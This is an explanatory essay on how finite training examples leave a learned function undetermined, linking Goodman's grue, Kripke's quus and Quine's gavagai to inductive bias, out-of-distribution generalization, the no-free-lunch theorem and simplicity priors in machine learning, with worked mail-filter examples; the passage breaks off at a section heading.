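# Grue, quus and what a finite set of training examples leaves undetermined

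## What a finite set of examples leaves open

Any finite list of examples fits many general rules that give different answers for cases not on the list, so the list alone does not determine which rule produced it. Philosophers call this *underdetermination* of a hypothesis by the evidence.

Three twentieth-century American philosophers drew different problems from what a finite set of examples leaves open. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain time t if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the same stones seem to support both the prediction that an emerald first examined after t will be green and the prediction that it will be blue. Saul Kripke, in a 1982 reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rules, invented "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum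 when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. He asked what makes it true that a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 meant plus and not quus. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and must work out whether the word means a rabbit or something else that is present whenever a rabbit is, such as an attached part of a rabbit.

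The same difficulty arises in machine learning because engineers teach machines by example. The first reason Nilsson (1998) gives for machine learning, in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, is that for some tasks people can supply pairs of inputs and outputs but can't concisely state how the two are related. Recognizing a cat in a photograph and giving a helpful answer are both tasks of this kind. Much of the work on AI alignment, the effort to have AI systems try to do what people want, also relies on teaching by example. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that most current alignment techniques work by shaping the data a model learns from.

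A *function* assigns one output to each possible input. A *learner* is a procedure that takes a finite set of *training examples*, usually inputs paired with correct outputs, and returns a function, which engineers call the model. In some kinds of training, the examples are actions with scores, as when a program plays a game for points. The *intended function* is the one the designer wants on all inputs, including those not in the training examples.

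### Four rules that fit the same six labels

Suppose an engineer wants a filter that sorts e-mail into junk and mail to keep. She describes each message by three yes/no features: whether it asks for money, whether its sender is unknown, and whether it contains a link. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. A filter assigns "junk" or "keep" to each input, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible filters.

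She labels six of the eight inputs. Messages with none of the features, only an unknown sender, or only a link are labeled "keep". Messages that ask for money and also have an unknown sender, a link or both are labeled "junk". The two unlabeled inputs are a request for money from a known sender with no link, and a message from an unknown sender that has a link but doesn't ask for money. Each could be "keep" or "junk", so four functions still fit her labels.

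| Rule that fits all six labels | Known sender asks for money, no link | Unknown sender, link, no request for money |
|---|---|---|
| Junk if it asks for money | junk | keep |
| Junk if it has at least two of the three features | keep | junk |
| Junk if it asks for money and has at least one other feature | keep | keep |
| Junk if it asks for money, or has both other features | junk | junk |

A sensible person might write down any of the four rules in the table, so the problem does not depend on contrived rules, though the arbitrary cutoffs in grue and quus can give that impression.

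Nilsson explains that each new labeled input rules out exactly half of the remaining functions, namely those that give it the wrong output. With N possible inputs there are 2^N yes/no functions to begin with, and after m distinct labeled inputs 2^(N − m) are left. For the mail filter that is 2^(8 − 6) = 4. A second copy of the same message rules out no further functions.

With 20 yes/no features, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs. An engineer who labels a million different inputs has covered 95 percent of them, which almost never happens in practice, but 48,576 remain unlabeled. The number of functions that fit the labels is 2^48,576, which has 14,623 digits. With 30 features, a million labels would cover less than 0.1 percent of the inputs.

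Real inputs are far richer than that. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) takes as its standard example a collection of 60,000 color photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. With the usual three 8-bit color values per pixel, about 10^7,398 such pictures are possible. Nearly all of them are visual noise that nobody will ever show to a classifier, so the size of the number is not in itself alarming. The problem is the open inputs that the model will actually be given.

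### More examples from the same source

How much it helps to collect more examples depends on where they come from. The *training distribution* is the process that generates the training examples, together with the probability it gives to each input. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of learning from data, assumes that the training examples and the new inputs are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. If the learner picks from a class of functions that is not too flexible, the theory guarantees that, given enough examples, the error rate on the sample is very probably close to the error rate on new inputs. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the shared distribution a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, of the kind that David Hume argued no one can justify without circularity.

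The guarantee covers only the average error on that distribution. Suppose each of the two open kinds of message makes up one in every 10,000 messages at the engineer's office. A sample of 1,000 messages then has about an 82 percent chance of containing neither. A filter that gets both kinds wrong makes an average of two mistakes in 10,000 messages, and most engineers would be pleased with it. If the office never receives either kind, a billion more examples will repeat the same six inputs. All four rules will still fit, and each will have an error rate of exactly zero on that office's mail.

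Suppose the company now installs the filter in its accounts department, where three messages in ten come from known colleagues who ask for money and send no link. If the engineer meant the rule about two features out of three, but the filter computes the rule about money, it will wrongly throw away all of these messages. Such inputs are *out-of-distribution*, meaning that they are unlike those that the training process produced, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

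A larger sample narrows the choice of function only on the inputs its source produces. A hundred messages from the accounts department would narrow it more than a billion from the original office, and one label on each of the two open inputs would determine the function. This works for eight inputs because anyone can list the ones without a label, which nobody can do for photographs or conversations.

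Test inputs can be more or less similar to the training data, which makes it easy to overrate a test. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, warn that some language benchmarks labeled "out-of-distribution" may be so close to the training data that a good score shows only that the model tolerates a small shift. They also consider the reply that a trained model has learned probabilities that apply to any new input, and ask what justifies assuming that new inputs follow the same distribution as the training sample.

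### Why a learner needs a bias

A learner that has to return one filter must choose among the four, and the six labels don't favor any of them. Whatever determines the choice is the learner's *inductive bias*, a term that doesn't imply unfairness. In a survey of the subject, Gordon and desJardins cite the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as whatever basis a learner has for preferring one rule to another when both fit the examples.

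Mitchell argued that a learner without such a basis cannot classify any case it has not seen. Suppose a learner considers every possible function and gives equal standing to all those that fit its examples. For any unlabeled input, each function that fits has a counterpart that differs from it only on that input. The counterpart also fits, because the examples do not include the input. The remaining functions therefore form pairs in which one answers "junk" and the other "keep", so a vote among them is always a tie, however many examples the learner has had and however closely the new input resembles them. The learner can only repeat the labels it was given, which Nilsson calls memorization, "a trivial sort of learning".

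Some functions are plainly more plausible than others, but judging one more plausible than its twin before the examples distinguish them requires a *prior*, a weight for each hypothesis that does not come from the examples. Such a prior is an inductive bias. The argument does not show which bias a learner ought to have. By the no-free-lunch theorem, a bias that helps with some target functions must hurt with others.

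Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, ran a larger version of the case on a computer. They used seven yes/no features, which give 128 inputs, and labeled 64 of them, so 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) still fit. One learner picked among these functions at random, each equally likely, and did no better than a coin toss on the other 64 inputs. They also trained neural networks, which compute functions using many adjustable numbers called weights, until the networks made no errors on the labeled inputs. A network with a strong bias toward simple functions predicted the remaining labels far better than the random learner when the target function was simple, but did poorly when the target was very complex.

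Biases come in two main forms. A learner can restrict the functions it considers, which Nilsson calls an absolute bias, or consider all of them and rank the ones that fit, which he calls a preference bias. In the mail example, a preference for rules that mention the fewest features picks the rule about money. A restriction might instead admit only filters that give each feature a number of points and mark a message as junk when its total reaches a threshold. Nilsson calls such functions "linearly separable". This restriction does not help with the six labels in the example, because all four rules can be written as such filters.

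With a different set of six labels, the bias leaves only one possible function. Suppose the engineer labels the inputs that have exactly one feature as "keep" and those that have exactly two as "junk". Every feature must then carry a positive number of points, since adding it to another feature lifts the total over the threshold. A message with all three features must therefore be "junk", and a message with none must be "keep". The only function left in the restricted class is the rule that a message is junk if it has at least two of the three features. Nilsson illustrates the same effect with a cube that has labels on six of its eight corners. The bias can single out a function only in combination with the examples, and whether it does depends on which examples the engineer happened to pick.

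In a neural network the bias has several sources, and few of them are rules that anyone explicitly chose. Gordon and desJardins distinguish bias in what a learner can represent from bias in how it searches. A network's design determines which functions it can represent. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the examples, and Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that it may reach only some of those functions. The result also depends on the random starting weights. Mingard and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 different random starting weights for each of several target functions, and the networks learned many different functions, all of which fit the labeled inputs without error.

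### Evidence, intention and outcome

The question "Which of the four rules is right for the engineer's six labels?" can mean three things, and people who discuss these cases do not always mean the same one.

It may concern the evidence, that is, which rule the six labels support for anyone who reasons well. Goodman's problem is of this kind. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) applies it to machine learning and describes it as the challenge of explaining why a green emerald confirms "emeralds are green" but not "emeralds are grue". Goodman assumed that everyone understands both words, and asked which of them a reasonable person may extend to new stones.

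The question may instead be which rule the engineer meant. Kripke's problem is about intention in this way. Someone could know every label she has ever given and still ask what makes it true that she was following one rule and not another. Barman and colleagues distinguish this problem from Hume's general doubt about induction and from any doubt about arithmetic; the issue is what fact makes "plus" refer to addition. Machine learning usually takes for granted that there is an intended rule. In Nilsson's textbook, the reader first imagines that there is a function, which the learner then has to guess. In the mail example it is not obvious that there is one, because the engineer may never have thought about a known sender who asks for money. If she answers "keep" when a colleague raises the case, she may be reporting what she meant all along, or she may be deciding it on the spot.

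Quine's linguist faces both problems, because he has to infer what a speaker means from the speaker's behavior. Quine concluded that if two translations fit all possible behavior, there is no further fact about which one is right. *Concept Alignment* (2024) puts a chatbot in the speaker's place and argues that its fluent English is not enough to show that its words mean what they mean to a person. The paper holds that any claim of mutual understanding has to rest on shared concepts.

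On the remaining reading, the question is which rule the filter will compute after training. This is the engineer's own problem, and it is empirical. For the mail filter, she can answer it by running the two open inputs. For a large network, any set of tests covers only another finite list of inputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress that two networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. They conclude that testing alone cannot give assurance about a widely deployed system.

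The three answers can all differ in a single case. Someone who thinks that evidence favors the simplest rule will say that the six labels support the rule about money. The engineer may have meant the rule that requires two of the three features. The network she trained may compute the rule that requires a request for money and one other feature. She needs the network to compute the rule she intended, but it would get all six training examples right whether or not it did.

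## Goodman's emeralds: one body of evidence, two predictions

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies expecting a pattern to continue. Bread has always nourished people, but there is no contradiction in supposing that the next loaf won't. The fact that similar patterns have continued before doesn't justify the expectation, because it is evidence about the future only if people already expect patterns to continue. Hume concluded that the expectation is a habit that people form by often seeing two things together, so that when they meet one they expect the other.

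Goodman thought that this problem had no answer and didn't need one. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, traces this view to a comparison with deduction. People justify a deductive argument by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and they justify the rules by showing that they agree with the arguments people accept in practice. Goodman called this circle virtuous and thought that people could justify induction in the same way. But logicians had written down the rules of deduction, and nobody had managed to do so for induction.

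Hume's account of habit leaves something out, because people form habits about only some of the regularities they see. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to expect the next piece to conduct it, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to expect the same of the man beside him. A predicate is a word or phrase that is true of some things and false of others. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if people may properly extend it from cases they have examined to cases they haven't. His "new riddle of induction", best known from his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, is to say which predicates are projectible and what makes them so.

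### Grue and bleen

In this example, the time t in the definition of grue is the start of 2036. Goodman paired grue with a second word, *bleen*, which swaps the two colors: it applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. Neither definition requires a stone to change color. A green emerald that a jeweler examined in 2020 is grue, and it will still be both green and grue in 2050.

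The riddle is a problem for the simple rule of induction that a generalization gains support from its instances. Suppose jewelers have examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green. Each stone is an instance of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", so by this rule the stones support both generalizations equally, although they predict different colors for any emerald dug up in 2036.

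The choice of blue is arbitrary. A predicate could instead cover green things examined before t and red things not examined before t, or soft things not examined before t. The thousand emeralds would then support the prediction that later emeralds will be red, or that they will be soft. Unless something limits the choice of predicates, the same evidence supports any prediction about the next stone.

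### Looking for a fault in the word

Many people say that "grue" is an illegitimate word, and that the simple rule works if it excludes such words. One complaint is that the definition of grue mentions a particular time. Another is that it defines grue in terms of green and blue, which seem more basic.

Goodman had one answer to both complaints. Imagine people who learned "grue" and "bleen" as their first color words. They would define the English word "green" as applying to objects that were examined before t and are grue, and to objects that were not examined before t and are bleen. This definition is correct, since an object not examined before t is bleen exactly when it is green. For these speakers, "green" is the word that mentions a date and has to be built out of two simpler words.

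Speaks distinguishes two ways of stating the ban on predicates that refer to times. If the ban covers only predicates that mention a time explicitly, it doesn't exclude "grue", which is a single word with no date in it. If it covers every predicate that someone could analyze into terms that refer to a time, it excludes all predicates, including "green".

*How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2004) argues that this symmetry is what was new in Goodman's riddle. It was already known that a pattern can continue in many ways, and in 1874 W. Stanley Jevons had given examples of number patterns that held for a while and then broke down. Goodman added an argument that seemed to work against every account of induction at once. Swapping green with grue and blue with bleen throughout turns each pair of definitions into the other, so a speaker who uses grue and bleen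 can match any formal advantage claimed for green with one for grue. An English speaker may object that a green emerald from before t and one from after t have the same color, while two grue emeralds from before and after t don't. But the other speaker has a word that he uses like "same", and by his standard the two grue emeralds match and the two green ones don't.

The remaining complaint is that grue is odd. It is, but anyone who wants to base a rule on its oddness has to say what makes it odd. The philosopher Richard Swinburne pointed to how people test for the two properties. Anyone can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date or the stone's history, but nobody can tell that it is grue without knowing whether somebody examined it before t. This difference between the words remains when the definitions are reversed, because it concerns what people can detect. But it depends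 on facts about human eyes and stones, which leaves open why those facts should matter for predicting an emerald's color.

### Entrenchment

Goodman looked for the difference between green and grue in the history of language. People have often projected green, meaning that they have examined some green things, predicted that others of the same sort would be green, and acted on the prediction. Hardly anyone has projected grue. Goodman called a predicate better *entrenched* the more often people have projected it or another predicate true of exactly the same things. When two hypotheses fit the same evidence but make conflicting predictions, he said, people should drop the one whose predicate is much less entrenched. To leave room for new scientific terms, he ruled out a new predicate only where it conflicts with a well-entrenched one, and he let it inherit some entrenchment from related older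 predicates.

This answer breaks the symmetry, since English speakers have projected green and not grue. But by the same rule, a community that had always projected grue would be right to expect blue emeralds in 2036. Goodman could accept this, because he set out to describe the practice that people regard as valid and had given up on showing that it will succeed.

But entrenchment probably does not describe the practice correctly. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, asks how anyone would measure it. A sentence that scientists combine with new background assumptions is a new hypothesis, so it isn't clear which past uses count. It is also unclear whether a kitchen experiment repeated a thousand times a day counts for more than a single particle physics experiment at CERN that took twenty years to prepare. Even where the measure is fairly clear,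 it gives wrong answers. An old theory with a long list of special corrections is better entrenched than a simple and accurate new theory, but scientists prefer the new one.

A further objection is that the record of past projections is itself a finite set of examples. Everyone who has called a thing green and predicted that others would be green did so before t. The record therefore fits both the claim that people were projecting green all along and the claim that they were projecting grue and will show it after t. Goodman needs people's past words to have picked out one class of things rather than the other, and whether they did is close to the question Kripke asks about "plus".

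*Goodman's Paradox* also argues that in some imaginary cases a reasonable person would project grue and not green. Suppose a dealer tells a buyer that he has sorted a box of stones so that she will see green ones until noon and blue ones afterwards. If t is noon and the buyer trusts him, she should take the morning's green stones as a sign that the box is sorted as he said, and expect blue stones in the afternoon. What she should expect depends on her background knowledge about the box, not on how long people have used the word "green". *Goodman's Paradox* treats entrenchment as one rough way of using such knowledge.

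### Natural kinds and natural properties

In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) connected grue to an older puzzle by the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, as an instance of the second sentence, seems to confirm the first. Quine concluded that "raven" and "black" are projectible but "non-raven" and "non-black" are not, just as green is projectible and grue is not. He suggested that projectible predicates all pick out natural kinds, or groups of things that really are similar. He thought people have an "innate flair" for such kinds.

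Quine argued that some standard of similarity must be innate, because without one nobody could learn by example. If a trainer rewards an animal for responding to a red circle, the animal will afterwards respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. An animal that found all new shapes equally similar could not form a habit. Mitchell made the same point about learners without a bias. Quine attributed the success of the innate standard to natural selection. Creatures that grouped things badly made bad predictions and tended to die before they could reproduce, so selection favored a sense of similarity that fits the world. Scientists then refine this sense and eventually replace much of it with groupings from their theories.

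Natural selection can explain why human expectations have fit the world so far. But it can't favor green over grue for the period after t, because any creature with an innate tendency to expect grue emeralds would have made the same successful predictions up to now. This limits Quine's explanation but doesn't refute it, since he did not claim to have answered Hume. Scorzato raises a more damaging objection, that nobody can say in advance which kinds are natural. It is hard to see why "quark" should be more natural than many artificial predicates, unless the reason is that quarks appear in the best theories of physics. But then people must already know which theories to accept before they can identify the kinds that were supposed to help them choose. He adds that a theory can use only natural kinds and still be absurd if it consists of a crude law and a long list of exceptions.

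Quine's innate standard belongs to human psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains the more usual sense, in which a kind is natural if the grouping doesn't depend on humans. The American philosopher David Lewis developed a view like this in the 1980s. He held that a few properties, such as mass and electric charge, are perfectly natural, and that others are more or less natural depending on how long it takes to define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones. A definition of green in those terms would be very long, and a definition of grue would be longer still, because it would have to include the definitions of green and blue and a reference to t. On this view, the people who grew up with grue are mistaken about which of their words is basic, even though their definitions are correct.

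On Lewis's view, the intuition that grue is odd tracks a real difference between properties. But the view assumes that green is more natural than grue, which people can't check independently. A speaker of the other language could insist that grue is more natural, and physicists' evidence against him would come from theories they reached by projecting their own predicates. Lewis treated a preference for natural properties as part of what makes beliefs reasonable. That would justify calling someone who expects blue emeralds unreasonable, but it doesn't show that he will be wrong.

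A statistician can put the preference for green into a prior instead, without saying where it comes from. Both hypotheses say that every emerald examined before t will be green, so both give the evidence E a probability of 1. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, it follows that

P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = P(all green) / P(all grue).

Someone who starts with a probability of 0.5 for "all green" and 0.0005 for "all grue" thinks the first is a thousand times more likely. Observing a thousand green emeralds, or a million, raises both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. The preference for "all green" therefore comes entirely from the prior. A popular reason for setting the prior this way is simplicity, which the next section examines.

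### What breaks the symmetry

Goodman's argument works against all accounts of induction only if green and grue are symmetric in every respect that could matter. Norton argues that this requirement defeats the argument, whether or not any fact about the world distinguishes green from grue.

In ordinary life there are such facts. Gems of the same type generally have the same physical properties, including their color, and nothing similar holds for properties like grue. Someone who knows this may infer from some green emeralds that all are green, but may not infer from some grue emeralds that all are grue. Norton bases this on what he calls a material theory of induction, which holds that no rule of induction applies everywhere and that each inductive inference is warranted by facts about its own subject. People learned this fact about gems through further inductions in chemistry and gemology,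 and Norton accepts that the question of warrant arises again for those inductions. He regards it as the old problem of choosing between continuations of a pattern, and thinks grue adds nothing to that problem.

A defender of Goodman can reply that those facts have counterparts too. If someone translates all of science into the grue language, so that every fact about green things becomes a fact about grue things, no scientific fact is left to break the symmetry. Norton answers that "all emeralds are green" in one language and "all emeralds are grue" in the other then most likely describe the same situation. Physicists reason similarly about Newton's theory of gravity. If they add a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere, every planet moves as before, because only differences in potential affect motion. They conclude that the two potentials describe the same field.

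Norton couldn't find a simple way to translate all of science using grue itself, so he used a similar case. Suppose that at time t every length and duration doubles, and every mass halves. The speed of light keeps its numerical value, since a doubled distance over a doubled time gives the same number, and so does Planck's constant, which fixes the scale of quantum effects. A green emerald that reflected light at 550 terahertz now reflects it at 275, which is infrared. But every clock, prism and color chart has changed to match, so no experiment would reveal the difference. Norton says that this is the same world in different units. He asks the reader to imagine a world without gravity, because otherwise the gravitational constant would appear four times larger and the example would fail.

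One could also get perfect symmetry by removing facts from the world. Norton imagines emeralds in the form of carved hands, each alone in its own space, with no way to carry a glove from one space to another. There is then no fact about whether two of these emeralds are both right-handed. The claim that all of them are right-handed and the claim that they are right-handed until t and left-handed afterwards both amount to the claim that none of them is a sphere.

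Norton claims only to refute the view that every account of induction must fail, and his argument succeeds. He hasn't shown which of two ordinary hypotheses to prefer when the relevant facts are missing or disputed. Scorzato makes the related objection that scientists rely on many unstated assumptions, which Norton's theory doesn't identify.

Scorzato proposes combining simplicity with a limit on what people can measure. Simplicity alone doesn't help, because anyone can define a symbol Ξ that packs all of a theory's laws into the single equation Ξ = 0, which gives every theory one short law. This generalizes the trick behind grue, since any strange theory looks simple in some vocabulary. But a theory must also specify which quantities people can measure directly, and how precisely. Scorzato postulates that a single direct measurement always gives a central value with a *convex* range of error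 around it, meaning a range with no gaps or dents. A single thermometer reading can be 20 degrees give or take one, but not "either about 20 or about 30".

Suppose t is midnight, and someone first sees an emerald at about that time, with a clock accurate to a minute. Her reading is "green, between 11:59 and 12:01", which is one unbroken range. In terms of grue and bleen, it becomes "grue, if it was before midnight, or bleen, if it was after", which is two separate ranges. She measured color and time, and calculated grueness from them. Scorzato considers someone who claims to have a device that detects grue directly. If the device reports one wide range that covers both possibilities, it is less accurate than a colorimeter and a clock. If it is equally accurate, its designer needs new laws of physics and at least one new measurable quantity, which makes the theory longer.

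He then defines the *epistemic complexity* of a theory as the length of its assumptions in the shortest version that is logically equivalent and predicts the same measurements to the same precision. Ξ = 0 no longer counts as a version of every theory, because in general nobody can measure Ξ directly with a convex range of error. One theory is better than another if it is neither more complex nor less accurate, and is clearly simpler or clearly more accurate. By this standard, "all emeralds are green" is better than "all emeralds are grue".

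He also applies the idea to the satirical theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and that everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer can state this theory as briefly as the ordinary view by coining a word for everyone except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, then saying that the people the word covers rarely lie. But using the word consistently would require every survey, whatever its subject, to ask whether respondents had lived in Bielefeld. Nobody has collected such data, so the short version doesn't fit existing measurements as well as the ordinary view does.

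The proposal gives a definite reason to treat green and grue differently, and it explains the difference more fully than the other answers here. It depends heavily on the claim that people can't choose what to measure directly. Whether a range has gaps depends on the scale used to plot it, and on a scale built for grue, the green readings are the ones that split. The way real instruments work favors the ordinary scale, but scientists know how instruments work by induction, which makes Scorzato's answer closer to Norton's than he suggests. Scorzato acknowledges that he describes how scientists choose theories and doesn't try to show that those theories will go on being true. His evidence is that the definition fits cases where scientists largely agree. He knows of no counterexample, but the published cases he lists in support are his own.

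### The same emeralds in two encodings

*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a short file from Stanford's AI laboratory, divides philosophical problems into those AI researchers must solve and those they must evade, and tentatively places the problem of natural kinds in the second group. In practice, engineers evade it by choosing how to represent their data, and that choice can determine what a learner predicts.

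Suppose that two engineers record the same thousand green emeralds for a learner. Each row has a label and an input s, which is 0 if someone examined the stone before t and 1 if nobody did. Anna uses the label 0 for green and 1 for blue, while Ben uses 0 for grue and 1 for bleen. Every stone in the sample is green and was examined before t, so both files contain the same thousand rows of "s = 0, label 0".

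The learner is biased toward labels that don't depend on time, so from either file it learns the function that outputs 0 whatever s is. When the engineers ask about an emerald that nobody examined before t, the learner outputs 0. Anna's code translates this as "green", and Ben's translates it as "grue", which for this stone means blue.

The same conflict arises with other preferences, because any learner that receives only the file must give both engineers the same answer, and for s = 1 they always read a given label as opposite colors. A learner that expected labels to change at t would answer 1, and would predict blue for Anna and green for Ben. If the learner gives a probability instead of a label, the engineers agree only when that probability is one half, as it is for the previous section's learner, which has no bias and predicts nothing. The prediction depends on both the preference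 and the code, so "prefers labels that don't change" describes a definite bias about emeralds only once someone says which labels.

An engineer can make green and grue perfectly symmetrical by accident, by leaving information out of a file, though Norton thought such symmetry took extraordinary contrivance. Nothing in these thousand rows distinguishes the two codes, but plenty of facts outside the file do, and a jeweler could settle the matter by examining an emerald in 2036. Instead of a date, the boundary can be any condition that all the training examples share, such as coming from one hospital or one office.

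Data from beyond the boundary can help even when it isn't about emeralds. Suppose that both files also contain green leaves, some examined before t and some not. Anna's leaves are all labelled 0, while Ben's are labelled 0 before the boundary and 1 after it, so the files now differ. A learner that treats emeralds like leaves will label the new emerald 0 for Anna and 1 for Ben, and both engineers will read this as "green". The leaves help only because of this further bias towards treating emeralds like leaves, which has the same role as the fact about gems in Norton's account.

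The effect also occurs with ordinary vocabulary. Suppose a learner prefers straight lines, and some quantity was 10 at the start of a study and 20 a year later. If the engineer gives the learner the raw numbers, it forecasts 60 for the end of year five, and if she gives it their logarithms, it forecasts 320. Both forecasts come from straight lines, and engineers routinely choose between raw numbers and logarithms, often for convenience.

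### Features that people would not project

In both examples a person picked the vocabulary. Large neural networks partly build their own, and they may come to rely on predicates that nobody would think of projecting. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Cameron Buckner proposed that this had already happened. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it, for example by labeling a photograph of a dog as a cat. The common explanation had been that the network was reacting to meaningless noise picked up from its training set.

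Buckner relied on a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that made this explanation hard to maintain. They altered training images so that an existing network misread them, then gave each image the wrong label that the network had assigned. To a person, the pictures looked mislabeled, with dogs labeled "cat". Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that go together with cats in ordinary photographs, even though people can't see them.

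Buckner drew the comparison with Goodman because these patterns are predictive but people would not project them. Some of the patterns might be real features of the world that human senses miss and that scientists could learn from, so he did not conclude that people are right and the networks wrong. Others might be artifacts, like lens flare in a photograph, which can help someone guess where the sun was but not what was in the scene. He argued that researchers needed a theory to tell the real features from the artifacts.

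The analogy with grue is loose in one respect. If emeralds stay green, a prediction based on grue fails for every emerald not examined before t. The hidden patterns, by contrast, keep working for new photographs from the same source and fail when someone deliberately alters the image.

Two later results bear on the proposal. Ang Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), tested whether the hidden patterns are still useful to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of an image. The hidden patterns were much less useful to these networks, while the patterns that people recognize remained useful. Li and colleagues concluded that the hidden patterns are closer to shortcuts that suit one way of training, which fits Buckner's category of artifacts better than his category of real but invisible features. In the same year, Vijay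 Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of altered images and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the image altered to look like a cat to a network more often than chance would predict, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255. The effect was small, but it suggests that people are somewhat sensitive to these patterns.

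## The no-free-lunch theorem and the appeal to simplicity

Most people who expect emeralds to stay green after t would say that "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue". This answer works only if simplicity belongs to the hypotheses themselves, not just to the words used to state them, and if simpler hypotheses are right more often. The no-free-lunch theorem seems to undermine the second condition, because if every possible target counts equally, a preference for simple functions does no better than a preference for complicated ones.

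### Averaging over every possible target

David Wolpert published the first "no-free-lunch" theorems in the 1990s. The version for learning from labeled examples concerns a finite set of inputs and, in its simplest form, two possible labels. The *target* is the function that gives the true labels, and a learner's error is the share of inputs outside the training set that it labels wrongly. Wolpert proved that every learner has an average error of 50 percent when all possible targets are counted equally.

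The mail filter is small enough to check by hand. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through the same case with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes/no features. The engineer has labeled six of the eight inputs, so four targets remain possible, and any learner must return one of four functions. The table gives the learner's error on the two unlabeled inputs.

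| If the target is | Learner returns "money" | Learner returns "two of three" | Learner returns "money and another" | Learner returns "money, or both others" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Two of three | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Money and another | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Money, or both others | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every column contains the same four numbers in a different order, so a learner that follows a sensible principle and one that guesses at random have the same average and the same chance of a perfect score. This happens because of the same pairing that made Mitchell's vote a tie.

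In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) applies the result to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. A scientist holds back some of her examples, checks which method best predicts them, and uses that method. Wolpert imagines a second scientist who uses the method that predicts them worst. Each scientist follows a fixed rule from data to predictions, so each counts as a learner, and averaged over all targets the second does as well as the first. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer the second procedure. He concludes that scientists share some bias about which targets are likely, a bias that nobody has managed to state mathematically.

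### Whether all targets deserve equal weight

Counting every target equally is the same as assuming that a separate toss of a fair coin decides each input's label. If coins decided which kinds of message were junk, knowing six of the labels would not help predict the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore describe equal weighting as an assumption that learning is impossible. It is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly under that assumption.

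Wolpert replies that he never recommended equal weights, which he regards as a tool for proving things about other cases. He adds that an uneven weighting could favor perverse targets as easily as sensible ones, and a further theorem shows that learners perform equally well on average over all possible weightings. Someone who trusts a particular learner therefore has to argue that the real weighting of targets suits it, not merely that it is uneven.

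Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of justification on the wrong side. Wolpert needs equal weights for his claim that all learners are equivalent, and he has not justified them. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the probability of a target, as if something in the universe drew targets at random. But they warn that critics who assert that the real weighting is uneven would have to justify that claim. They accept a weaker result that needs no weighting. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some target on which it does badly and another learner does well.

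They also point out that many standard methods need the user to supply a class of functions to choose from, as well as data. Theorists can show that such a method does about as well as possible relative to that class. This justifies the method, but the bias comes from the person who chose the class.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested the assumption of equal weights against real data. If coin tosses decided the labels, the chance of compressing a list of them by 100 bits or more would be below one in 10^29. They trained neural networks on photographs and on tables of records, then used each network's predictions to compress the true labels. A label takes one bit to record if the network gives it probability one half, and about 0.015 bits if the network gives it probability 0.99. They added the bits needed to store the network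 and the code that unpacks the labels. For most of the data sets, the total was still well below the length of the uncompressed labels, so coin tosses almost certainly did not produce them.

Goldblum and colleagues then rearranged records about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into small "images" and gave them to networks designed for photographs. Those networks are built on the assumption that neighboring pixels are related, which does not hold for these records, but they still predicted well. The researchers conclude that problems from unrelated fields share a kind of simple structure, so one learner with a bias toward simplicity can handle many of them.

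This is good evidence against equal weights, at least for the data sets that people collect, though people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern. Rejecting equal weights removes the enormous number of targets with no pattern, but it does not help with emeralds, because both of Goodman's hypotheses have a pattern. A list of a million labels that are all "green" is easy to compress, and so is a list that is "green" up to a certain date and "blue" afterwards.

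### Simplicity as description length

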